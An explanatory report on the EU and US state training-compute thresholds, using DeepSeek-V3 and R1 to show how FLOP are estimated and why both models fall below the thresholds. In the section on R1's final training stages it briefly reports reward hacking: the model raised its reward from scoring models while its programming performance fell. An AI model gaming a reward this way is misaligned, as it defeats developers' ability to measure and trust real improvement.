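# Highly capable AI models trained below the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP legal thresholds

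## The two thresholds and how training compute is counted

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. ("FLOP per second" measures a chip's speed.) Laws in Europe and the United States use training compute to decide which models face the strictest rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. Developers have trained strong models with less than 10^25 FLOP, including V3 and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the strictest rules do not automatically apply to these models.

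A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, pre-training, software feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. Pre-training can run through trillions of tokens and has traditionally used most of the compute. The next stage, post-training, consists mainly of fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training process strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Both stages use computing operations, and much of the legal detail concerns which of them to count.

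### Why lawmakers count operations

Regulators would ideally measure a model's capabilities directly, but Recital 111 of the AI Act acknowledges that the full range of these capabilities may become clear only once the model is on the market. The Act therefore uses training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives several reasons for using training compute as a proxy for capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it performs. Developers can estimate compute before training starts and know it before release. Using more compute also costs more, so a threshold mostly covers companies with a lot of money and spares university groups. Outsiders may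 be able to check the figure too, since a cloud company can see how many chips a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data.

In the same study, Erben and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in compute as a measure of capability. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given level of ability requires. Pre-training compute has also become a weaker indicator of capability, as developers get more of their gains from synthetic data (text that a model has written) and from letting a model reason longer when it answers a question. Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best measure available before release, but they recommend it only for finding the ten or twenty most advanced models at a given time. They advise against using it to track a fixed level of ability over the years, because algorithmic progress makes that increasingly hard.

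That advice matters for reading the EU threshold, which is a fixed number standing in for a moving target.

### The EU presumption

The AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models, and a model under 10^25 FLOP can still be in the lower one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider, roughly whoever develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duty if they meet certain conditions and do not count as posing systemic risk.

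*Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, places a model in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities". Under the article's second paragraph, a model is presumed to have such capabilities when the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold by individual decision, and it can revise the threshold.

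The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission reads this as a relative standard that rises as the field advances. A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP could therefore outperform every model that existed when the Act passed and still lack high-impact capabilities in the legal sense, because newer models are more capable. A model trained with little compute could in principle meet the definition, but in practice classification depends almost entirely on the compute figure. As long as the Commission has adopted no further benchmarks, under its guidelines only two events oblige a provider to notify it, crossing 10^25 FLOP and a sufficiently large modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

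Under *Article 52* of the Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies allocate chips for a large run well in advance, the Commission's guidelines call for providers to estimate compute before pre-training begins and to notify the Commission then if the estimate is above the threshold. The notice must give the compute to two significant figures and describe the method used to calculate it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking the total, because the Commission treats everything the provider later does to the model as part of the same model's lifecycle, and further post-training can take the total over the threshold.

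A provider may seek to rebut the presumption by arguing, with its notification, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, for instance because its benchmark scores (results on standard tests) are well below the leaders'. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Pointing to safeguards does not help, because the Commission considers that a model still poses a risk even when good safeguards mitigate it.

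Unless that argument succeeds, the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity to protect the model against theft and tampering. The European Commission publishes a list of the models in this class. Its summary page, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, describes the 10^25 figure as "currently under review".

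These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, according to its *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give providers of models already on the market before August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of 2026, postponed other parts of the Act, notably the rules for high-risk systems, but did not change the compute presumption.

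The Commission may demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, order risk-reducing measures, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical talks with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with the formal powers kept for cases where talks fail.

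### The state trigger

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model that others can adapt to many uses) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53* that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or modification. The statute lists reinforcement learning among these later stages.

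Under this law, compute determines only whether a company is a "frontier developer". Most of the law's obligations apply to "large frontier developers", which also have annual gross revenues above $500 million. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, these companies must write, follow and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage), and publish a transparency report for each model they release. Companies that meet only the compute threshold must publish a more general transparency report.

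New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 figure, is also aimed at developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European threshold creates a presumption about capability, which a provider can contest. The Commission can also designate models that fall below it. The American threshold, by contrast, is part of a definition. In California, a model trained with 1.1×10^26 FLOP is a frontier model and one trained with 9×10^25 FLOP is not, regardless of how well either performs. A model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP falls under the EU presumption but outside the state definition.

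### Two ways to estimate the number

The European Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. An annex gives two ways to estimate training compute.

The first starts from the hardware:

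C = N · L · H · U

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, and H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed the chips achieved. Training runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data or for one another.

One of the annex's examples is an image generator with a billion parameters. Its developer reported 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100, so N × L is 200,000 × 3,600, or 7.2×10^8 chip-seconds. The annex uses a peak speed of 3×10^14 FLOP per second and assumes 50% utilisation. Multiplying the three figures gives about 1.1×10^23 FLOP, which the annex rounds to 10^23.

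The same formula can convert the legal thresholds into chip time. On Nvidia's later H100 chip, with the annex's figures of 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on a cluster of 10,000 chips. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take the same cluster nearly eight months.

The second route starts from the model itself:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

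The 6PD rule estimates training compute as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting a token again each time the model trains on it. The annex applies the rule to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 6 × 3.8×10^9 × 3.3×10^12 ≈ 7.5×10^22 FLOP.

The factor of six is the number of operations per parameter for each training token. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes two: multiplying the parameter by an incoming number and adding the result to a sum. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the error, takes about four: one multiplication and addition to carry the error signal to the layer below, and another to compute the change to the parameter. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, warns that some measuring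 software counts a multiplication and addition as one operation, because chips execute them as one instruction. Mixing the two conventions makes an estimate wrong by a factor of two.

The rule ignores the work of relating each token to the others in its context, which grows with the length of the text the model handles at once. The guidelines allow this shortcut if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context, a condition that practically every language model meets. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues that the guidelines cite, applies the condition to the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. Widths are in the thousands, while parameter counts are often in the billions, so the correct condition is much stricter, and training on very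 long texts can take noticeably more compute than 6PD suggests.

### Active parameters

The guidelines give the 6PD rule for "dense" models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many of the strongest recent models are instead mixture-of-experts models, which divide much of the network into parallel blocks called experts. A small component called a router sends each token to a few of them. For that token, the other experts perform no multiplications in the forward pass and need no corrections computed in the backward pass.

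The number of operations per token therefore depends on the active parameters, the ones the token passes through, so P in the formula must be the number of active parameters. The annex does not mention mixture-of-experts models, but its more general version of the rule gives the same result, because compute equals the number of passes times the operations in each pass, and idle experts perform no operations.

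Whether the formula uses total or active parameters can decide a model's legal status. For a model with 600 billion total parameters, 30 billion of them active, and 10 trillion training tokens, using total parameters gives 3.6×10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold. Using active parameters, which is correct, gives 1.8×10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the threshold. A developer can thus increase a model's total parameters, and often its abilities, with little effect on the compute counted toward the threshold.

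### What the EU count includes

For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission's general rule is that providers should count the cumulative total of all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The annex covers particular cases.

| Compute spent on | Counted? | Reason in the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other step that updates the parameters | Yes | Contributes directly to the model |
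| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Yes | Selecting the good samples required making all of them |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges, averages or uses as a starting point | Yes | None beyond the general rule |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | Hard to tell apart from other public data |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No | None |
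| Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning | No | None |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No | They diagnose and do not improve the model |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No | None |

Under the rule on discarded samples, if a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Reinforcement learning also produces many attempts for each useful one. The general rule seems to cover those attempts too, though the annex does not mention the technique by name.

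Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, called the parent. The compute used to generate those outputs counts if the data are not public, but the compute used to train the parent does not. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, about two operations per active parameter, so a parent with 100 billion active parameters could generate a trillion tokens with 2×10^23 FLOP, or 2% of the EU threshold. Training the parent may have taken a hundred times as much compute, all of which would count if the developer had started from the parent's weights instead.

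California's definition does not go into this detail. It lists the original run and the later modifications, and does not mention synthetic data.

For the EU threshold, the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Developers increasingly train with shorter, less exact numbers, for example 8 bits instead of 16, because chips process them faster. Anyone using the hardware formula has to know which format the developer chose, because the H100's peak speed roughly doubles from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

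The Commission accepts estimates of training compute. A provider may use any method, as long as the result is in its best judgement accurate to within 30% of the number it reports, and it must document its assumptions and the uncertainty. The true value behind a report of 9×10^24 FLOP could therefore be above or below the 10^25 threshold. People outside the company usually have less information. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that papers often do not report training compute in a straightforward way, so the staff of Epoch's model database, which many researchers rely on, have to work it out from what the developer did disclose.

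## DeepSeek-V3, a GPT-4o rival trained with about 3.3×10^24 FLOP

On 26 December 2024 DeepSeek, which the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer finances, released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model whose trained parameters anyone can download. In the company's own tests it beat GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model, on most measures of knowledge, mathematics and programming. DeepSeek also published V3's parameter count, token count, chip type and chip-hours, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose for their models. Outsiders can therefore work out V3's training compute by both usual methods and check whether the results agree.

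### Counting from the architecture

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6PD rule gives:

6 × 37×10^9 × 14.8×10^12 ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the state threshold. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* gives the same figure, rounded to 3×10^24 FLOP.

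The rule leaves out attention, the work of relating tokens to one another. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, includes it and reports about 250 billion operations per token when training on passages of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion under the rule (6 × 37 billion). Over the whole dataset, this comes to 3.7×10^24 FLOP. Some engineers also count attention from each token to later ones, which a language model never uses, and this raises the total to about 4.1×10^24. That is about a quarter more than the rule's estimate of 3.3×10^24, but still far below 10^25.

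### Counting from the hardware

DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market under US export controls, with slower links between chips. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

The total is almost exactly 10^10 chip-seconds. The H800's peak speed for 16-bit numbers is 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second, the figure used in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Running at that speed for the whole period, the chips would have performed 9.9×10^24 FLOP. The hardware formula matches the architecture estimate of 3.3×10^24 FLOP only if utilisation was 33%.

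Other published figures support this. Zhao and colleagues measured V3's training speed on a cluster of 2,048 H800s at 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that pace, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, which matches 2,664,000 chip-hours spread over 2,048 chips. They give utilisation as 38.9% of the 16-bit peak, which is higher than 33% because they include attention and leave out the stages after pre-training. Within days of the release, Tony (2025) relayed an outside estimate of 39.0% in *Inside DeepSeek-V3*. All the inputs come from DeepSeek, so the agreement shows that its numbers are consistent but does not independently verify them.

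An outsider who knew only the chip type and the number of chip-hours could easily have misestimated DeepSeek-V3's training compute. DeepSeek did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the H800's peak is about 1.98×10^15 FLOP per second, twice its 16-bit peak. The outsider might naturally have used the 8-bit peak and assumed 40% utilisation, a reasonable guess for a well-run cluster.

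| Peak speed used (FLOP per second) | Utilisation | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 9.89×10^14 (16-bit) | 33% | 3.3×10^24 |
| 1.4×10^15 (a lower figure for 8-bit) | 40% | 5.6×10^24 |
| 1.98×10^15 (8-bit) | 40% | 7.9×10^24 |
| 1.98×10^15 (8-bit) | 50% | 9.9×10^24 |

A commenter in *Artemium's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, estimated 5.6×10^24 FLOP around the time of the release and rounded it up to 6×10^24. Using the full 8-bit peak gives 7.9×10^24, more than double the architecture figure but still under the EU threshold. The last row assumes 50% utilisation, as in the European Commission's worked example, and its result is within 1% of that threshold.

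These estimates are too high because V3's training reached only about 17% of the 8-bit peak. (Epoch AI's figure is 23% because it assumes DeepSeek had the slower plug-in version of the H800. Zhao and colleagues say it was the faster one.) Some of the arithmetic was done in 16 bits or more, and the chips lost a lot of time to communication. The experts are on different chips, so the cluster has to send each token's data to the chips that hold its experts and then collect the results. Epoch AI calculated that sending the data out in the forward pass alone would have taken more than 11 days over the cluster's network if DeepSeek had done nothing to reduce the traffic. DeepSeek overlapped communication with calculation and restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. Even so, up to 20 of the processing units on each chip were busy moving data.

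### The scores at release

DeepSeek ran all the tests in this table, including those on its rivals' models. Scores are percentages. The compute figures for the other three models come from Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3×10^24 | 3.8×10^25 | 3.8×10^25 (imputed) | 3.6×10^25 (imputed) |
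| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge and reasoning) | 75.9 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 78.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 51.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2 | 73.8 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0 | 24.5 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
| SimpleQA (recall of obscure facts) | 24.9 | 17.1 | 38.2 | 28.4 |

V3 scored higher than Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, on all five tests. It beat GPT-4o on four but scored clearly lower on SimpleQA. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than V3 except in mathematics. DeepSeek compared V3 with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had since updated, and a company testing its own product can make many small choices that favor it.

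Outside opinion of V3 was favourable, with reservations. In *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert reported that V3 had entered the top ten on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two unnamed models. Lambert used it daily for a week and found it very capable, but thought its post-training shallow. Tony noted that V3 did worse than the leading models on AidanBench, which tests how varied a model's answers are. Epoch AI put DeepSeek about six months behind the leading American companies in how efficiently it turned compute into ability. Newer models have long since overtaken all four in the table, so the scores now matter as a record of what a model trained with 3.3×10^24 FLOP could do in late 2024.

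The comparison with Llama is the most reliable because Meta disclosed enough to calculate its training compute directly. V3 outperformed Llama with less than a tenth of the compute. The comparisons with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are weaker because Epoch AI had no training details for them and estimated their compute from benchmark scores. The claim that V3 matched their scores with a tenth of their compute is therefore partly circular. If OpenAI and Anthropic also trained more efficiently than the developers of the models Epoch AI based its estimates on, the true gap in compute is smaller.

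### How the design saved operations

Most of the saving comes from the sparse experts. In each of V3's 61 layers, attention first collects information from earlier tokens, and a second block then processes each token on its own. In a dense model, that second block holds most of the parameters. In 58 of V3's layers, DeepSeek divided it into 256 small experts, plus one more that every token passes through. A router scores the 256 experts for each token and picks the best eight, and the layer adds their outputs together. Each token therefore uses one in 32 of the selectable experts, which by Epoch AI's calculation contain 653 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters.

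If all 671 billion parameters had been active, training on the same dataset would have required 6×10^25 FLOP, six times the EU threshold. That figure overstates the compute saved by activating only some of the parameters, since a dense model of that size would presumably have been better than V3. Comparisons with real dense models are more informative. Zhao and colleagues report that V3 takes 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B and 394 billion for Qwen-72B, a Chinese model with about a ninth of V3's total parameters.

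Sparse models are hard to train well because the router may send most tokens to a few experts. The other experts then learn little, and the chips holding the heavily used ones become a bottleneck. Developers had usually added a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but this competes with the goal of predicting text. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus in the router's ranking. The training software lowers the bonus of an overused expert and raises that of an underused one, so the main objective needs little or no penalty.

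The second design choice, compressed attention, mostly saves memory. For each token it processes, a model computes a "key", which is used to determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and a "value", which holds the information those later tokens retrieve. A model that is generating text has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. V3 instead stores one short list of numbers per token, from which it can recover both. Zhao and colleagues put the storage at 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B.

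This makes long conversations cheaper to serve, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations in training, and it increases the number during text generation. According to Epoch AI, V3's attention takes as much arithmetic as the rest of the model once the context reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for Llama 3 70B. Compressed attention could save training compute only by improving quality, because a better design needs less training to reach a given score. In DeepSeek's experiments on the earlier V2, models with compressed attention performed better than models with the usual memory-saving alternatives, but Epoch AI was unsure how far to trust those experiments.

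Multi-token prediction also extracts more training signal from each token. In ordinary pre-training, the model predicts the next token at every position and the training process corrects it once. DeepSeek added a one-layer module that predicts the token after that, so each position supplies two corrections. The module adds a few per cent to the operations per token, which the 6PD figure leaves out, but the addition is worthwhile if the model learns more from the same text. After training, the module can also draft a token ahead for the main model to check. Zhao and colleagues report that the model accepts 80% to 90% of these drafts and generates text 1.8 times as fast.

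Nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much each choice contributed, and Lambert called it debatable which mattered most. But Epoch AI's comparison with Llama 3 70B suggests that their combined effect was large, since that model used about twice as much compute as V3 and did significantly worse on benchmarks. Better data may explain part of the difference.

Some of V3's training data may have come from other companies' models. Tony reported that V3 sometimes said it was ChatGPT when asked what model it was. DeepSeek may have trained on OpenAI's outputs deliberately, or it may have collected ChatGPT text from the web, where there was plenty of it by 2024. Lambert thought the amount of ChatGPT text online had made deliberate training hard to prove. If DeepSeek did train on OpenAI's outputs deliberately, some of V3's ability came from compute that OpenAI paid for.

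### What 8-bit arithmetic changes

8-bit numbers are faster to process than 16-bit ones and take half the memory. But their rounding errors can build up over trillions of tokens and spoil a training run. DeepSeek limited these errors by giving each small block of numbers its own scale and adding up results at higher precision. Before the main run, it tested the method on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, and the loss of accuracy compared with 16-bit training stayed below 0.25%.

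None of this lowers the FLOP count under EU rules, because the Commission counts operations regardless of their numerical precision. In the hardware formula, the 8-bit format raises the chips' speed but shortens the training time, so the product stays the same. With 16-bit numbers throughout, V3 would still have needed 3.3×10^24 FLOP, but training would have taken more weeks and cost more. A developer with a fixed budget gets closer to the threshold by using the 8-bit format, because the same money buys more operations.

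V3 took far fewer chip-hours to train than Llama 3.1 405B, almost entirely because it needed fewer operations. The programmer Simon Willison compared V3's 2.8 million chip-hours with Llama's 30.8 million and quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who described the difference as roughly 11 times less compute. Although chip-hours and FLOP can diverge widely, Llama's 3.8×10^25 FLOP is also between 11 and 12 times V3's total. Each chip therefore did about the same amount of work per hour in both runs, some 1.2×10^18 operations. Slower links between chips and the traffic between experts seem to have offset whatever speed DeepSeek gained from using 8-bit numbers.

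### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The company stated that this figure covered only V3's official training and excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure nonetheless circulated widely as the cost of building a rival to GPT-4o.

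Epoch AI found it implausible that DeepSeek had understated the chip-hours, as some critics suspected. A model with V3's architecture and dataset needs about 3×10^24 FLOP, and the reported hours are more than enough to supply that. Epoch AI considered the hours "if anything high", given how little of the chips' peak speed DeepSeek managed to use, and was more puzzled by why the run had cost so much.

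Lambert accepted the reported GPU hours and considered the final run a good measure of training efficiency, but argued that pricing that run at market rates and calling the result the cost of the model is deceptive. Developers test ideas on many small models before training a big one, and Lambert guessed that these pre-training experiments had used two to four times the compute reported for V3. DeepSeek also had to pay 139 technical authors. Lambert estimated that a year of DeepSeek's operations cost closer to $500 million, with wide error bars. heise online's *DeepSeek* likewise reported that the company was said to have access to tens of thousands of chips, and that the published figure was probably a small part of the total cost.

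Later evidence from other companies supports Lambert's general point. Denain and Wu compared spending on final training runs with total spending on research and development compute, using the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers and an earlier estimate for OpenAI. Final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was in that range, the research and development compute behind V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million. This estimate is rough because the percentages cover all the models a company released over about a year, and DeepSeek has published no comparable accounts.

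### Why the research runs do not count

Counting research experiments would raise V3's compute as well as its cost, and could put the model over the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. If Lambert's guess is right, the experiments took between 6.6×10^24 and 1.3×10^25 FLOP. Adding the final run gives a total between 9.9×10^24 and 1.6×10^25 FLOP, from just under the threshold to well over it.

The European Commission (2025) does exclude this compute, under its exemption for exploratory research. V3's development fits that exemption closely. Zhao and colleagues explain that DeepSeek tested each technique extensively on small models, did minimal tuning at large scale, and then combined the techniques in a single full run. The test runs adjusted the parameters of other models, and DeepSeek carried over to V3 only the knowledge of which techniques worked.

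Counting research compute toward the thresholds would be hard, since much of the knowledge behind V3 came from outside DeepSeek. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) traced 17 of V3's pre-training techniques to the papers that introduced them and found that DeepSeek had developed only five. Even that share may be too high, because companies tend to cite their own work. Regulators would have to decide whether DeepSeek's total includes experiments at Google or at a university. Counting research might also add less compute than expected. Barnett found that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 techniques catalogued across V3 and Llama 3 with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. These figures cover only published experiments.

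The exclusion does not cover compute used to generate private training data, and DeepSeek did use an early reasoning model from its R1 series to write examples for V3's post-training. But the amount was small. At the run's average speed, DeepSeek could have processed fewer than 30 billion tokens in the 5,000 chip-hours of post-training. Even if it had used a model of V3's size to generate a hundred tokens for every one it kept, that would have added only about 2×10^23 FLOP. To bring the total to 10^25 FLOP, it would have had to generate about 90 trillion tokens, six times as many as were used in V3's pre-training.

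## DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled models

On 20 January 2025, less than four weeks after V3, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this type of model in September 2024 with o1. DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, the version of V3 with pre-training but no post-training, so R1's total training compute includes nearly all of the 3.3×10^24 FLOP used to train V3.

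### Learning from checkable answers

DeepSeek first made an experimental model called R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training it by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, without human solutions to imitate. The problems came from mathematics, programming, science and logic, and a program could check every answer, for example by comparing a number with the reference answer or running code against tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to mark automatically.

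For each question the model wrote 16 answers. Each answer earned a reward for being right and for keeping its working between the required markers. The training software then compared the rewards within the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and A_i is its "advantage". Suppose four of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The software adjusts the parameters to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, but limits how much one update can change the model. If all 16 answers are wrong, their rewards are identical and the model can't learn from them, so the method works only on a model that can already solve some of the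 problems.

This method is called group relative policy optimization. The older standard method trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the rewards. Using the group's average reward instead saves the compute that second network would need.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 512 answers. The answers grew longer during training, and the model increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, though it was not directly rewarded for either. Its score on AIME 2024, a math competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

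### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's working was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was weak at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and made R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, made largely by cleaning up R1-Zero's answers.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
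3. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 reasoning samples, kept only correct ones, added 200,000 samples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and fine-tuned V3-Base afresh on the whole set.
4. It ran another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. In the last 400, other models also scored the answers for helpfulness and safety.

DeepSeek kept the last part of training short because the model learned to get higher rewards from the scoring models without getting better. In one test, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

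R1-Zero already had most of R1's mathematical ability. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, only two points more than R1-Zero. The later training stages led to much larger gains in competitive programming and in instruction following, where the IF-Eval score rose from 46.6 to 83.3.

### The compute R1 added

DeepSeek did not say in January 2025 how much computing this had taken, but it later gave the chip-hours in the supplement to the paper's *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Converting chip-hours into FLOP requires a guess at utilisation, which DeepSeek has not disclosed. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, less than for pre-training, because much of the time is spent generating text, which uses chips inefficiently. The table applies that range to the H800's peak 16-bit speed.

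| Stage | H800 hours (disclosed) | FLOP at 5% to 20% utilisation (inferred) | FLOP at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 1.8×10^22 to 7.2×10^22 | 3.6×10^23 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | 9×10^20 to 3.6×10^21 | 1.8×10^22 |
| R1 | 41,000 | 7×10^21 to 2.9×10^22 | 1.5×10^23 |
| Total | 147,000 | 2.6×10^22 to 1.0×10^23 | 5.2×10^23 |

Adding V3's compute gives a total of 3.3×10^24 to 3.4×10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold. The utilisation figure is a guess, but even if the chips had run constantly at their full 8-bit speed, which is impossible in practice, the total would be 4.3×10^24 FLOP, still under half the threshold. At 20% utilisation, DeepSeek would have needed more than 60 times as many hours of post-training to reach 10^25 FLOP.

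The hours exclude trial runs on a model with 30 billion parameters, which fall under the EU exemption for exploratory research. It is less clear whether R1-Zero's training counts, since R1 started again from V3-Base and learned from R1-Zero only through its outputs. But under the European Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle, V3, R1-Zero and R1 are legally one model, so it is safest to count the training of all three.

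Before the GPU hours were published, Epoch AI estimated from token counts that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 6.1×10^23 FLOP. It took 8,000 steps and an average answer of 4,000 tokens from the figures in the original paper. For each token, it assumed eight operations per active parameter, four to generate the token, because V3's attention takes a lot of compute in long texts, and four for the backward pass. The paper didn't give the number of answers per step, so Epoch AI used the settings from an earlier DeepSeek project, 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, and flagged this as its biggest uncertainty.

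That was far too high. DeepSeek's 101,000 chip-hours could not have supplied 6.1×10^23 FLOP at 16-bit precision even at full speed. With the disclosed 10,400 steps and 512 answers per step, the same formula gives:

10,400 × 512 × 4,000 × 37×10^9 × 8 ≈ 6.3×10^21 FLOP

This is about a hundredth of the original estimate and now falls below the hardware range. Either the chips ran at under 2% utilisation or the answers averaged well over 4,000 tokens. Longer answers probably explain part of the difference, because DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, after which answers became much longer.

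The hundredfold error did not change R1's legal status. Even Epoch AI's figure, doubled to allow for the second round of reinforcement learning, would have brought the total to only about 4.5×10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds.

### R1 against o1

DeepSeek tested its own models but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. All figures are percentages except the Codeforces rating.

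| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| LiveCodeBench (recent programming problems) | 36.2 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
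| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
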